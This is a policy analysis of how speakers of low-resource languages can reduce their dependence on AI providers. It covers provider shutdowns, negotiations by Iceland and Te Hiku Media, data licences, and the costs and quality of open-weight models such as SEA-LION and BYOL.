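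However, two American providers are still subject to the same government. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Adding a Chinese or European provider would spread that risk, but its government could also restrict access.

The second model also has to work in the language. Having speakers judge its answers would cost about $180, a third of the price of comparing three models. That is a reasonable annual expense for a service with thousands of callers, and the team would know how well the fallback performs before needing it.

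Intermediaries such as OpenRouter let a team send requests to many models through one connection, which makes switching quick. Some can switch automatically, but this could send Yoruba callers to a model that nobody has tested in Yoruba. Greenberg Traurig also warns companies to check their rules on data and their promises to customers before they redirect requests.

Software of this kind doesn't seem to help developers move on time. In Kim's unadjusted figures, 70% of moves were late where the software was already in place, compared with 72% where it wasn't. Kim concludes that it makes the fix smaller, but the median number of lines added was 20 with the software and eight without, perhaps because larger projects are more likely to use it.

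Contracts can help customers with enough money to negotiate. OpenAI says it can sometimes provide dedicated capacity that keeps a model available after its shutdown date, and it refers interested customers to its sales team. The Romanian company asked for an extension and said it might soon spend $50,000 a month. Later in the thread, a service that handles millions of minutes of calls a month wrote that support and sales had never replied. A farm line that spends a few hundred dollars a month can't expect better treatment. Some shutdowns are also beyond the reach of a contract, since no contract with Anthropic would have kept Fable 5 running on 12 June.

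A downloaded model is the surest defence against changed or lost access. When OpenAI closes its hosted Whisper in February, anyone with a copy of the open-weight version can keep using it. The copy won't change unless its owner changes it, and no provider can switch it off. A downloaded model may be weaker in the language than the hosted one, and the team has to pay for computers to run it, but it could still answer common questions during an interruption of a few weeks. The team needs to test this fallback beforehand.

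Export controls can affect this option too. According to Inquirer's *US Government orders Anthropic to shut down Fable and Mythos*, earlier controls mostly covered chips and computing equipment, which anyone running a large model needs. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. The rule exempted open-weight models. A later rule might cover them and could stop a team from getting the next version, though it would be very hard to recall copies already on computers in Lagos or Lilongwe.

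## Bargaining with providers and withholding language data

A small phone line for farmers can't negotiate terms with OpenAI, but a government might, and so might an archive with recordings that exist nowhere else. If either can change how a provider treats a language, the language's speakers gain some control without giving up the hosted model.

### What a community can bargain with

| Source of leverage | Why a provider might respond | Weakness |
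|---|---|---|
| A large market | Better service would bring in paying customers | Many speakers are poor, and bilingual ones may already pay for the English service |
| A state | Governments buy services for schools and ministries, and they make laws | Ministers may care more about investment than about minority languages |
| Scarce data | The data could improve the model | They lose value once similar material is on the web |
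| Expert speakers | They notice mistakes that the provider's staff can't | A provider needs only a few dozen and can hire them one by one |
| Public criticism | Bad publicity can cost a company customers and goodwill | Few journalists cover small languages |

The price of scarce data depends on what the provider could get without a deal. Suppose better speech recognition in Kanuri would be worth $100,000 to a provider, and it could get $70,000 of that value by using recordings from the web. The provider would then pay an archive at most $30,000 for its recordings, however long they took to make. If the archive refused to sell, the provider would also lose only $30,000.

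### What Iceland gave OpenAI and what it got

Icelandic has about 350,000 speakers, too few to be much of a market, but Iceland had a committed government, good data and expert speakers. The Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs' *The Icelandic Approach* (2024) recounts how the president and the culture minister led a delegation to American technology companies in May 2022. One meeting resulted in a collaboration between OpenAI and Miðeind, an Icelandic software company. The Government of Iceland announced the collaboration in *Head start for Icelandic* (March 2023).

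OpenAI's *Government of Iceland* describes the first stage. Miðeind recruited 40 volunteers to write prompts for GPT-4, which produced four answers to each. A volunteer picked the best answer and edited it into an ideal one, and OpenAI used the results for further training. Miðeind had earlier fine-tuned GPT-3 on 300,000 Icelandic examples, with disappointing results. OpenAI says the new method produced results with just 100 examples.

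Some language communities may not be able to afford this method, because Iceland contributed far more than corrections. By September 2024 it had made over 4 billion words of good Icelandic text available to OpenAI, along with tests to measure progress. That was more than twice what the African Languages Lab gathered in Hausa, which has over a hundred times as many speakers as Icelandic. Iceland had the text because its government had funded a language technology programme from 2019 to 2023.

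It is hard to say how much the cooperation improved the models. OpenAI's page shows GPT-3 and ChatGPT getting Donald Duck's Icelandic name wrong and GPT-4 getting it right (Andrés Önd). But GPT-4 was already much better at Icelandic than its predecessor when Miðeind recruited the volunteers, so their work may not have contributed to that answer. After the first round of training, GPT-4 still made grammatical mistakes in a reply about babies napping outdoors. The Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs says Miðeind's tests confirmed gradual improvement with each new version, but it gives no scores. Comparing the models' progress in Icelandic with their progress in Faroese, a similar language with no such agreement, would be more informative.

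Iceland may also have influenced the tokenizer, which ordinary customers cannot change. Miðeind's experiments showed that it handled rare letters poorly and split words inefficiently. The ministry says the exchanges that followed helped improve later models, especially GPT-4o, which has a larger and more multilingual vocabulary. However, the same vocabulary cut Hindi's token premium by two-thirds, so OpenAI had reason to make the change for much larger markets than Iceland.

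Iceland's arrangement with OpenAI was less of an exchange than *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) suggests when it cites Iceland as a country that traded its data for access. The government had already released the programme's datasets under licences that let anyone use them commercially for free, so OpenAI needed no agreement to train on them. Neither side's account mentions any Icelandic rights over the weights, prices or retirement dates. Icelandic developers will lose GPT-4o when OpenAI shuts it down for everyone in January 2027.

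The open licences still made sense for Iceland. The government wanted Icelandic in as many products as possible, and a language that small was at greater risk of neglect than of exploitation. OpenAI's competitors can use the same data, which makes Iceland less dependent on OpenAI. But the government could probably have asked OpenAI for a small commitment in return for Icelandic speakers' help, such as running Miðeind's tests on each new model before release and publishing the scores.

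Iceland's writers negotiated firmer conditions than its government did. They worried that models would reproduce their books or imitate their style. Under a compromise with the Writers' Union, the language programme cuts manuscripts into fragments of about 500 words, shuffles them and by default removes the authors' names. This protects the writers even if a company ignores the licence, because the company never receives the book intact.

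Iceland has continued to invest in its language since then. In 2024, the Ministry of Culture, Innovation and Higher Education set out a second language technology programme for 2024 to 2026 (*Language Technology Programme for Iceland*, 2024). Arnþórsson argued in *Opinber gögn eru þjóðarauðlind* (June 2026) that public data are a national resource and that the state must build its own language model. In October 2026, a government-appointed group made 69 proposals on AI, covering language technology, data and copyright (Iceland Review, *Iceland AI Report Sets Out 69 Proposals for Schools, Language and Government*, 2026).

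Iceland's government still deals with OpenAI. Teige (2026) reports in *Iceland Brings AI Into Cyber Defense* that two Icelandic agencies received access in November to a restricted OpenAI cybersecurity model. They got access through a screening programme for governments, so OpenAI decides who may use the model.

### What Chile signed

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement with Chile's science ministry to explore using AI for the ministry's paperwork, train civil servants and help start-ups. The agreement isn't binding and commits nobody to invest or buy anything (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*). A joint team will settle the details later. A US Commerce Department programme that promotes American AI abroad supports the deal.

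Chile has promised less than Iceland gave, and in return has been invited to further talks. The agreement's announced aims concern administration and business, so it offers nothing specific to speakers of Mapudungun, the language of Chile's Mapuche people. In May, Malta agreed with OpenAI to give its citizens free ChatGPT Plus, a more tangible benefit, but one that gives them no say over the model.

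Language can be the main purpose of such an agreement. The Welsh Government partnered with OpenAI to improve ChatGPT's Welsh, although Wales is not a sovereign state, according to McKay's *Welsh Government Partners with OpenAI to improve Welsh language ChatGPT*. Welsh has about 875,000 speakers and, unlike most languages of that size, a minister responsible for it.

### What "sovereign AI" leaves with the vendor

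Governments can also buy products that vendors advertise as "sovereign AI". Meinhardt and colleagues at Stanford HAI reviewed such products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. They found that the products can give a country more control over computing, data and the local use of models, but often change how it depends on the vendor without ending that dependence.

The cloud companies offer three levels of separation. At the first, the vendor runs the service but keeps data within a chosen territory, and Microsoft lets customers hold the encryption keys. At the second, a local company usually runs the vendor's technology, to put the data beyond the reach of foreign authorities. The third, used mostly by defence and security agencies, disconnects the system from the vendor's network.

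Suppose a Nigerian ministry bought the second kind for the Yoruba farm line. A Nigerian company would process the calls in Nigeria under Nigerian law, which would matter to a farmer who mentioned an illness or a debt. But if the service used a closed model, the vendor would still choose the model's tokenizer and training data and decide most of what the model refuses. A disconnected system might keep running despite an order like the one against Fable 5, although Meinhardt and colleagues question how disconnected such systems are.

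OpenAI offers governments local data centres and versions of its models adapted to their languages, and by June 2026 it had 18 country initiatives under way. Governments can't inspect or alter the underlying model, and OpenAI can withdraw, as it did when it shelved its British data-centre project. Nvidia gives customers more control, because it publishes open-weight models and tools for training them. But a country that builds everything on Nvidia's chips would have to rewrite much of its software to switch to another company's chips.

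Stanford HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the report's authors is a consultant to Google. The report's criticism of the vendors is more credible because those ties would be a reason to soften it. However, the findings are based on public announcements, and some governments may have negotiated better terms in private contracts.

### Why Te Hiku Media refused to sell

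Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station and technology organisation in the far north of New Zealand, chose to withhold its data. It belongs to five Māori tribes and has recorded their elders since the 1990s, in interviews and at community meetings. Its archive holds about 1,000 hours of Māori speech, according to The Spinoff.

Te Hiku Media's *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022) explains how the archive became training data. The staff digitised the tapes and began transcribing them, but the work was so slow that in 2018 they obtained public funding to teach computers Māori. They built an app to collect more recordings from speakers, then the first synthetic Māori voice and a transcription tool called Kaituhi.

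Large technology companies then tried to buy rights to the data, but Te Hiku refused. Peter-Lucas Jones, now Te Hiku's chief executive, explains why in Gazibara's *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights*. He says the authorities had beaten the language out of his grandparents' generation, and he thought the companies were hoping to "sell our language back to us as a service." Te Hiku also decided against releasing the data openly, because large companies have the money and equipment to profit from open data and most Māori don't.

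Te Hiku's licence follows the Māori principle of *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. The speakers still own their recordings, which Te Hiku looks after. Anyone who wants the data or the tools has to ask, and Te Hiku decides according to Māori custom. Any benefit has to go back to the people the data came from. According to The Spinoff, the licence also forbids using the tools for discrimination or surveillance.

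Deciding access by custom is more flexible than using a standard licence, but applicants are less sure what the answer will be. Specific agreements can set out the terms. For example, New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2024), published conditions for one set of archive recordings in an announcement involving Te Hiku. The conditions rule out making money from access, allow only material that has already been broadcast, forbid any reuse the parties haven't agreed to, and require a check on how well the tools handle dialect and old names.

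Te Hiku Media's published terms for Kaituhi also forbid using the tool to build Māori datasets or language models. OpenAI and Anthropic likewise restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors. Te Hiku has a better justification, since it is protecting a community's chance to develop its own technology. But a Māori student who wanted to train a model on Kaituhi's transcripts would still need permission.

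Te Hiku's refusal kept its archive from the companies but didn't stop them from training models on Māori. In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. That included 1,381 hours labelled as Māori, according to The Japan Times (2023), more than Te Hiku's whole archive. The true amount may be lower, because OpenAI acknowledged in its Whisper paper that most of its supposed Welsh translation data was actually English. Four members of Te Hiku's team responded with the essay *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023).

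### Whether any of these rules binds a company that collects public text

Other groups have written rules that many communities can use, such as the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. Under these principles, data about Indigenous peoples should benefit them, and they should have authority over its use. Anyone who uses the data should answer to them and put their rights and wellbeing first.

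Okolo and Tano (2024) warn in *Closing the gap* that ordinary open licences can let companies profit from data without benefiting the contributors. African legal scholars wrote the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence to address this problem. It lets users in Africa and other developing countries use a dataset much as they would under an ordinary open licence, but requires users in rich countries to share benefits with the community that supplied it.

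| Rules | Whom they bind | What they mean for a company that collects public text |
|---|---|---|
| CARE principles | Organisations that adopt them, or whose funders require them | Nothing, unless the company adopts them |
| Te Hiku's licence | People who get data or tools from Te Hiku | Nothing, if the company finds its Māori text or speech elsewhere |
| Nwulite Obodo licence | People who use a dataset released under it | It applies only to that dataset, and only where the law requires permission to use it |

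A licence gives permission for something the law would otherwise forbid, so a company that doesn't need permission can ignore it. In 2025 two US federal judges ruled that training on books was fair use in the cases before them. European Union law lets companies mine text they can lawfully read unless the copyright holder has opted out. Copyright belongs to authors and publishers, not to a language community, so a newspaper in Lagos can opt out only for its own Yoruba articles, not for everything written in Yoruba. Even a clear breach would be hard to prove, because providers rarely disclose what they trained on.

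The surest way to keep recordings from a company is not to publish them, but that can also keep them from the community. Te Hiku warns in its article that locking knowledge away can stop people passing it on to their descendants. About 84% of the five tribes' members live outside the region, so they need to hear the archive online. Te Hiku built its own platform for this, which gives it more control than YouTube would, but people can still record anything that is publicly playable.

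### When speakers don't want to be included

In the case of Romani, Okolo and Tano question the assumption that speakers want models to understand them, which underlies most arguments about low-resource languages. Google has added Romani to Google Translate, and they fear that this could expose its speakers to disinformation, manipulation and abuse without their consent. As evidence, they cite cases in Hungary and Romania in which police misused translations from Romani to target young people.

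Okolo and Tano don't give details of the cases or say that the police used Google's tool, but the danger is plausible for any group whose language gives it some privacy from a hostile authority. A translator that helps a Romani patient read a hospital letter also helps a police officer read the patient's messages, and better translation could increase both the benefit and the harm.

Romani speakers live in many countries and have no state of their own, so no single body could give or refuse consent for all of them. Google could still have asked Romani organisations in several countries what they feared, and started by offering translation only into Romani, which helps speakers read official letters without helping the police read letters written in Romani. Such a limit wouldn't last once another company offered translation in both directions.

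### Whom the negotiators represent

The organisations that negotiate have their own interests. Miðeind planned to run its voice assistant, Embla, on GPT-4, so it stood to gain from better Icelandic in OpenAI's models. In *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, Taiuru accuses Te Hiku of a conflict of interest for criticising Lionbridge, a translation company, while competing with it to digitise Māori. Taiuru argues that no person or tribe owns the language and that it will recover only if everyone can use it everywhere. But Taiuru also warns that people lose control of their voices once somebody records them, and that automation could hurt interpreters and native speakers.

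National governments may be poor advocates for their smaller languages. *Sovereign AI* (Vota, 2026), an opinion piece hostile to national AI projects, notes that Nigeria's AI strategy lists Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon as stakeholders in drafting it. Kenya's policy names American companies as investors and acknowledges that relying on outside funding may limit the country's autonomy. Kanuri speakers would need Nigerian officials to press those companies about Kanuri, but the officials may be more interested in attracting a data centre.

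A provider is more likely to share control when it needs a community's cooperation and has a commercial reason to seek it. Google worked with Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, to collect recordings of African American English, and the university owns and manages the dataset. For control over data, this arrangement is better than Iceland's. But African American English has millions of speakers in Google's home market and a well-known university that could act for them, and most small language communities have neither.

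Small communities might do better by acting together. The Icelandic ministry has proposed an international set of tests that would combine a model's average score across languages with a measure of how much the scores vary. Suppose one model scores 90, 90 and 30 in three languages and another scores 70 in each. Both average 70, but if the combined score is the average minus the standard deviation, the first model gets 42 and the second 70. A provider that wanted the top rank would have to improve its worst language, even if its speakers had never negotiated with a provider. Someone would still have to write the test in each language, including languages such as Kanuri.

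## What open-weight and community-built models give back, and at what cost

Speakers who can't persuade a provider to improve its model can run one of their own. They can download an open-weight model and either use it unchanged or continue training it on local text, or they can train a small model from scratch.

| Route | Powers it returns | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Run an open-weight model unchanged | To keep the service running, to leave, to set the rules, and to inspect the weights | The developer's training data, tokenizer and licence; chips or a cloud company; an engineer |
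| Continue its training on local text | The same, and to modify | The same, plus specialists, computers for training and often a hosted model that writes or translates text |
| Train a small model from scratch | The same, plus full inspection, since the team chooses the data and the tokenizer | Chips and specialists |

None of these options stops an outside company from training on text that is already public. But a community that trains its own model can use recordings it would never give to a provider, as Te Hiku Media does with its archive. Whether speakers can afford the resulting model depends mainly on how many of them use it.

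### When running a model costs less than renting one

Suppose a team pays F a month for a machine and someone to look after it, however many questions arrive. Each question then costs s on the team's machine, mostly for electricity, or a through an API. For q questions a month, the bills are F + sq and aq. They are equal at

q* = F/(a − s).

Above q* the team's own machine is cheaper. If s is as large as a, it never is.

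Token premiums affect both costs. Let a₀ and s₀ be the costs of an English request, and let P and R be the language's premiums on the API's tokenizer and the open model's. If all the text is in that language,

q* = F/(Pa₀ − Rs₀).

If F is $1,000 and an English request costs 0.2 cents through the API and 0.05 cents on the team's machine, the break-even point is about 667,000 English requests a month. With a premium of 2.37 on both tokenizers, it falls to 281,000, because the cost per request rises more through the API than on the team's machine. But with Roy and colleagues' Bengali premiums of 1.56 on OpenAI's tokenizer and 4.50 on Qwen2.5's, it rises to 1.15 million.

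To use real prices, the team needs the cost of renting a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs these models. *Democratizing AI Development* (Udandarao and Misra, 2025) gives a price of 67 rupees an hour, or roughly 75 cents, on an Indian government portal. Teams elsewhere would probably pay more. At that rate, a GPU left on all month would cost about $550. Adding $450 for part of an engineer's time would bring F to $1,000. The rent covers electricity, so s is close to zero.

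The table shows how many questions a month the farm line would need to break even, assuming 3,000 input and 400 output tokens per question, as before. In the Yoruba column, only the question and answer are in Yoruba, and OpenAI's premium of 2.37 is assumed to apply to all three hosted models. The price of Gemini 3.1 Pro, $2 for input and $12 for output, comes from a list on Hugging Face.

| Hosted model that the team would replace | English | Yoruba |
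|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 2,000,000 | 1,270,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93,000 | 57,000 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50,000 | 32,000 |

The answer depends far more on which hosted model the team would otherwise rent than on the token premium. A model that fits on one GPU can replace Luna but not Argon, so the first row applies to most farm lines.

One GPU might not handle that many calls. AI Singapore's *Qwen SEA LION v4.5 27B IT* describes an open-weight model for Southeast Asia that needs 51 gigabytes of memory and generates 49 tokens a second on an Nvidia H100, answering one request at a time. At that speed, a Yoruba answer of 948 tokens would take nearly 20 seconds, and the machine could produce about 134,000 such answers a month running nonstop. To break even with Luna, it would have to answer nine or ten callers at once, day and night. Servers can handle several requests at once, but farmers'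 calls aren't spread evenly around the clock.

Most small services get too few questions to keep the machine busy. At 10,000 questions a month, it would be in use for about 55 of the month's 730 hours, and each answer would cost 10 cents, compared with less than a tenth of a cent on Luna. Switching the machine off at night would reduce this cost a little.

A team can avoid paying for idle hardware by renting an open-weight model from a company that hosts it. FINAL Bench (2026) listed DeepSeek V3.2 at $0.14 per million input tokens and GLM-5 at $0.35 in March 2026. If the host raised its price or closed, the team could take the same model elsewhere. The host could still alter the model without notice, as Chauvin and colleagues found, so the team should keep its own copy and test the host's answers.

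### The Indian survey and its 33% saving

Udandarao and Misra are more optimistic about the cost of local models. They surveyed 160 Indian developers, students and enthusiasts, of whom 39% had no budget for AI tools and 15% ran models on their own machines. They then followed 20 people for ten weeks, ten using local models and ten using OpenAI's or Anthropic's APIs. They report that local models cost 33% less but don't show how they calculated that figure.

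Judging by the paper's prices, the saving appears to be a projection. A suitable graphics card cost 45,000 to 60,000 rupees, and similar work through an API cost 2,200 to 4,500 rupees a month. Ignoring electricity, the card would take 10 to 27 months to pay for itself, longer than the ten-week study. A 33% saving would take 15 to 41 months of steady use. The paper gives no calculation for that figure or for the 95% reduction it mentions elsewhere.

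In the study, people with local models ran about twice as many experiments as the API group and tried an average of 4.7 models, compared with 2.3. With ten people in each group and no mention of random assignment, this is weak evidence, but it is plausible because another experiment costs almost nothing once someone has bought the graphics card. For a student trying fifty ways to improve a model's Kanuri, that may matter more than the average cost per answer. But the study's cards have only 12 gigabytes of memory, so they suit small or heavily compressed models.

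### Matching the method to the amount of text

Running an open-weight model unchanged doesn't improve its Chichewa. In *BYOL* ("Bring Your Own Language"), Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) propose choosing how to improve a model in a given language based on how many words of that language are in FineWeb2, a cleaned collection of web text.

| Words available | Proposed method |
|---|---|
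| Up to 5 million | Translate questions into English and answers back |
| 5 million to 2 billion | Continue the training of an open-weight model |
| 2 billion to 100 billion | Fine-tune lightly |
| Over 100 billion | Existing models already support the language well |

They tried the second method on Chichewa and Māori, starting from Google's open-weight Gemma 3.

1. They collected web text in the language and had a large model tidy it. They added equal shares of English text and of English text that Microsoft's Azure Translator had put into the language. The mixture came to 433 million tokens for Chichewa and 745 million for Māori.
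2. They continued the training of Gemma 3 on this text, in versions with 1, 4 and 12 billion weights.
3. They fine-tuned the result on questions and answers, many of them also translated by machine.
4. They merged the 4- and 12-billion versions with Google's chat version of Gemma, to recover skills that the new training had weakened.

The last step is simple arithmetic on the weights. If G is the original Gemma, C Google's chat version and E the language expert, the merged model is

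M = G + α(C − G) + β(E − G).

Each difference in brackets is the change made by one round of training, and α and β set how much of each change to keep. For Chichewa, the researchers used 0.4 and 0.6. Before merging, the expert had become worse in many other languages, and merging reversed nearly all of that loss without further training.

The table compares the merged models with Gemma on their average score across all the tests and on one exam, a short, professionally translated version of Global-MMLU.

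| Model | Chichewa, average | Chichewa, exam | Māori, average | Māori, exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 36.9 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 35.1 |
| BYOL, 4 billion | 50.9 | 53.6 | 48.4 | 47.6 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 44.5 | 55.0 | 42.8 | 43.5 |
| BYOL, 12 billion | 55.5 | 66.2 | 52.3 | 52.5 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 49.9 | 62.6 | 45.5 | 54.6 |

The extra training clearly helped, adding 8 to 13 points on the exam to a model of the same size. The paper's more striking claim, that the 4-billion model beats a Gemma nearly seven times larger, holds only for average scores. Nine of the 12 tests in those averages were machine-translated, like much of the training text, so the BYOL models may have scored higher partly because they were used to translated Chichewa. On the professionally translated exam, the largest Gemma beat the 4-billion model in both languages and lost to the 12-billion model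 only in Chichewa.

Zamir and colleagues also say that their 12-billion-parameter models answer questions about a text about as well as GPT-4o. GPT-5 judged the Chichewa answers and picked the BYOL model's 49% of the time. No Chichewa speakers judged them. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model that OpenAI is about to retire.

The project relied on hosted tools throughout. Azure Translator produced much of the text, and OpenAI's models wrote test sentences and judged answers. But one experiment suggests a team could do without most of these tools. Before any fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model averaged 40.0 in Chichewa. Training it on raw Chichewa web text raised the average to 48.8. Tidying that text and adding English text and translations raised it by only another three points. About three-quarters of the gain therefore came from text that Chichewa speakers had already put on the web.

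Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, has too little text for this method, so the researchers instead trained a translator on parliamentary records, news and children's books, some obtained through a partnership with the Government of Nunavut. It translated better than Azure in both directions. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 lost more than half their exam accuracy when questions were in Inuktitut, and translating the questions into English first recovered 11.5 to 14.6 percentage points.

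That experiment didn't test answering in Inuktitut, which a service would also need to do, because the exam was multiple-choice. The translator scored 33 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, when translating into English, but only 16 when translating into Inuktitut. Inuktitut's long words make a high score harder to achieve, so the difference may exaggerate the loss of quality. A community that took this route would control the translator, but a provider would still control the model that answers the questions unless the community also ran an English model.

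### Very small models

*Pearl-Chat*, the Luganda model released in October 2026, was trained from scratch. It has 8.5 million parameters, while the largest Gemma 3 has about 3,000 times as many. Its developers trained it in 227 seconds on 3.3 million tokens, roughly half of them from the Bible.

The model's makers report a BLEU score of 0.94 out of 1 on six questions the model had not seen, which would be extraordinary for any model. One question asks the model where in Uganda it lives, and the expected answer is that it is a computer program that works in a computer to help people in Luganda. The model could hardly have produced that sentence word for word, as it did, unless the 510 training dialogues contained something very similar, and the makers had checked only for exact duplicates. The score probably reflects memorization more than command of Luganda.

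The model also can't process more than 256 tokens at a time, while the farm line's questions take 3,000 once the forecast and manuals are included. It does show that two people can build every part of a language model, including a tokenizer suited to Luganda, with a few minutes of computing on an old GPU. Building such a model has some value as training for Ugandan engineers, who could later work on larger ones. But it doesn't support the paper's claim that communities can build accurate models from scratch without commercial APIs.

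Fendji (2026), in *Towards Model as a Library*, proposes using phones to fill in survey forms by voice, offline. This avoids the shortage of text by giving up open conversation. Suppose a form asks which crop a farmer planted. Speakers record each possible answer, typically five to ten times, and a small speech model on the phone turns each recording into a list of numbers. The phone stores the average of those lists as the pattern for that word. When a farmer answers, the phone compares the new recording with every stored pattern and picks the closest, or asks again if none is close enough.

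Such a system can return only words that somebody has recorded, so it can't invent a crop, but it can still mistake "beans" for another crop on its list. Fendji estimates from published figures for similar models that the software would take up 46 to 202 kilobytes and respond in 20 to 60 milliseconds on an Android phone. Nobody has measured how accurately the system would recognise words in the field. The design also has no settled way to handle spoken numbers, which most farm surveys need.

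If it works, the approach would return more powers to the community than a larger model does. A field worker could add a local crop name in minutes, the recordings could stay in the village, and no provider could switch the system off. Someone would still have to train the shared speech model, and the community would have to agree on whose word for a crop to use. The system could only record what a farmer planted, so it couldn't advise on when to plant.

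### SEA-LION's borrowed foundations

Singapore has used public money to try several of these approaches. AI Singapore, a national programme funded by the National Research Foundation, develops SEA-LION, a family of open-weight models for Southeast Asian languages. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the programme trained the first version from scratch in 2023, partly to avoid copyrighted text, using its own tokenizer and a trillion tokens. Even so, 64% of the training text was in English and 13% was in Southeast Asian languages.

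Later versions of SEA-LION adapt other developers' models. GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* lists Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Apertus as foundations. The fourth generation includes one model based on Google's Gemma 3 and another based on Alibaba's Qwen, which AI Singapore trained with Alibaba's technical support, according to TechNode's *Singapore’s national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba’s Qwen* (2025). The newest version, described in *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), builds on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.

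Carnegie warns that adapting foreign models merely shifts the dependence to established companies. That is true of the training data and the chips, but AI Singapore has shown that it can switch to a different base model when a better one appears. Customers of a hosted model can switch too, but they can't take their fine-tuned weights with them or keep the old version running while they test the new one.

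Adapting a finished model also takes surprisingly little computing. The first stage of training for version 4.8 used 32 Nvidia H200 GPUs for 114 hours on the smaller model and 187 hours on the larger. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, this would cost about $11,000 and $18,000. Staff cost much more. The description of version 4.5 names 41 team members, and few language communities could employ even four people.

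Changing the base model can put particular languages at a disadvantage. When AI Singapore moved SEA-LION to an Nvidia model, it kept Nvidia's tokenizer, which needs about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as SEA-LION's previous one. The developers found that more training text couldn't fully make up for this. Replacing the tokenizer would have meant changing and retraining parts of the model, so they left it for later. A customer of a hosted model would also have had to keep the existing tokenizer.

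### How far open models trail

*DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check on SEA-LION. Researchers at Google tested models on five tasks in 12 Southeast Asian languages, using professional translations. The table gives average scores for the eight languages they class as low-resource, including Burmese, Khmer and Lao. For translation, lower scores are better.

| Model | Maths | Science | Questions about a text | Translation from English |
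|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (hosted) | 96.4 | 86.1 | 81.7 | 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (hosted) | 95.4 | 82.6 | 80.3 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (hosted) | 92.8 | 83.3 | 65.8 | 3.5 |
| SEA-LION v4, 27 billion | 83.8 | 71.5 | 74.4 | 6.0 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 83.6 | 71.5 | 73.9 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 38.8 | 24.5 | 37.2 | 14.8 |

SEA-LION trails the best hosted model by about 13 points in maths, 15 in science and 7 on questions about a text. Luna's low score on the text questions is misleading because it often paraphrased when the test required an exact quotation. In Thai, Indonesian, Vietnamese and Filipino, SEA-LION's gap in maths is only four points. Communities therefore lose the most quality by owning a model in the languages that hosted models used to serve worst.

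SEA-LION is also barely better than the Gemma model it came from. According to *OpenSeal* (2026), AI Singapore trained the Gemma-based version on about 500 billion more tokens in 11 languages. Four of the eight low-resource languages in the test weren't among them, which would reduce any overall gain. But SEA-LION was within one point of Gemma even in the four better-resourced languages, which were all in the training data. By contrast, 433 million tokens made a large difference in Chichewa, probably because Gemma was so weak in it to begin with.

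SEA-LION does better on AI Singapore's own tests. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* reports that the same generation of SEA-LION ranked fourth of 55 models on SEA-HELM, which includes tests of local culture, and that it runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. On an updated SEA-HELM, SEA-LION version 4.8 raised the larger Nemotron's score from 49.3 to 63.4. SEA-LION may well handle idiom and customs better than the models it is built on, and translated maths problems don't measure that. But AI Singapore develops both SEA-LION and SEA-HELM, and the 14-point gain is over an unadapted open-weight model, not over Gemini or Claude.

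DeepSEA's main comparison probably makes the gap between open-weight and hosted models look wider than it is. The open-weight models it compares date from 2024 and 2025, and the best open-weight models of late 2026, most of them Chinese, are generally only some months behind the best hosted ones. But these newer open-weight models are far too large for one GPU, so a team that can afford only a small model faces a gap closer to the one in the table.

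Models for a single language also become outdated quickly. In Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), four of the ten best models were open-weight and multilingual, while models built for Arabic did worse. The newest family of Arabic models in the comparison was more than a year old, which may explain the result. A community that trains a model once keeps a stable model, but a general model may be better at the community's language within a year or two.

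How much the gap between open and commercial models matters depends on the task. A small local model should be enough to sort calls into questions about pests, prices and weather, since that doesn't require solving science problems. The gap matters more when a farm hotline has to give advice in Khmer, because open models fall furthest behind in translation and a mistranslated dose could ruin a crop. Such a hotline might reasonably use a commercial API for translation and run the rest of the system itself.

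It is hard to judge how much SEA-LION is used. GovInsider mentions local businesses and non-profits that have built services on it. In late 2024, Carnegie found that SEA-LION had 282 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users give stars to projects they like, while Llama 3 had 27,500. Stars reflect developers' interest and don't measure how many people get answers in Burmese.

### Sarvam and the sellers of independence

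India's best-known effort comes from Sarvam, a private company. It released a model with 105 billion weights in 2026 and plans one with a trillion, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). The government's own programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has a budget of more than 103 billion rupees, or about $1.1 billion.

The article reports that Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan said in a November 2026 speech that India was "exporting data and importing intelligence", as it had once exported cotton and imported cloth. Pak-Sun Ting, the founder of Votee AI, a Hong Kong company with a Cantonese model, made a similar argument in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* (Gordon, 2026). Ting said customers don't want to be tethered to anyone "who can turn it off".

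Both founders sell the alternative they recommend, so their warnings need independent evidence. The order against Fable 5 supports Ting's warning, because it showed that a government can make a hosted model unavailable within hours. Raghavan's warning is less certain. Foreign companies can learn from Indian users' questions, and OpenAI lists material from users among its training sources, but how much a customer gives away depends on the contract and on where the provider processes the data.

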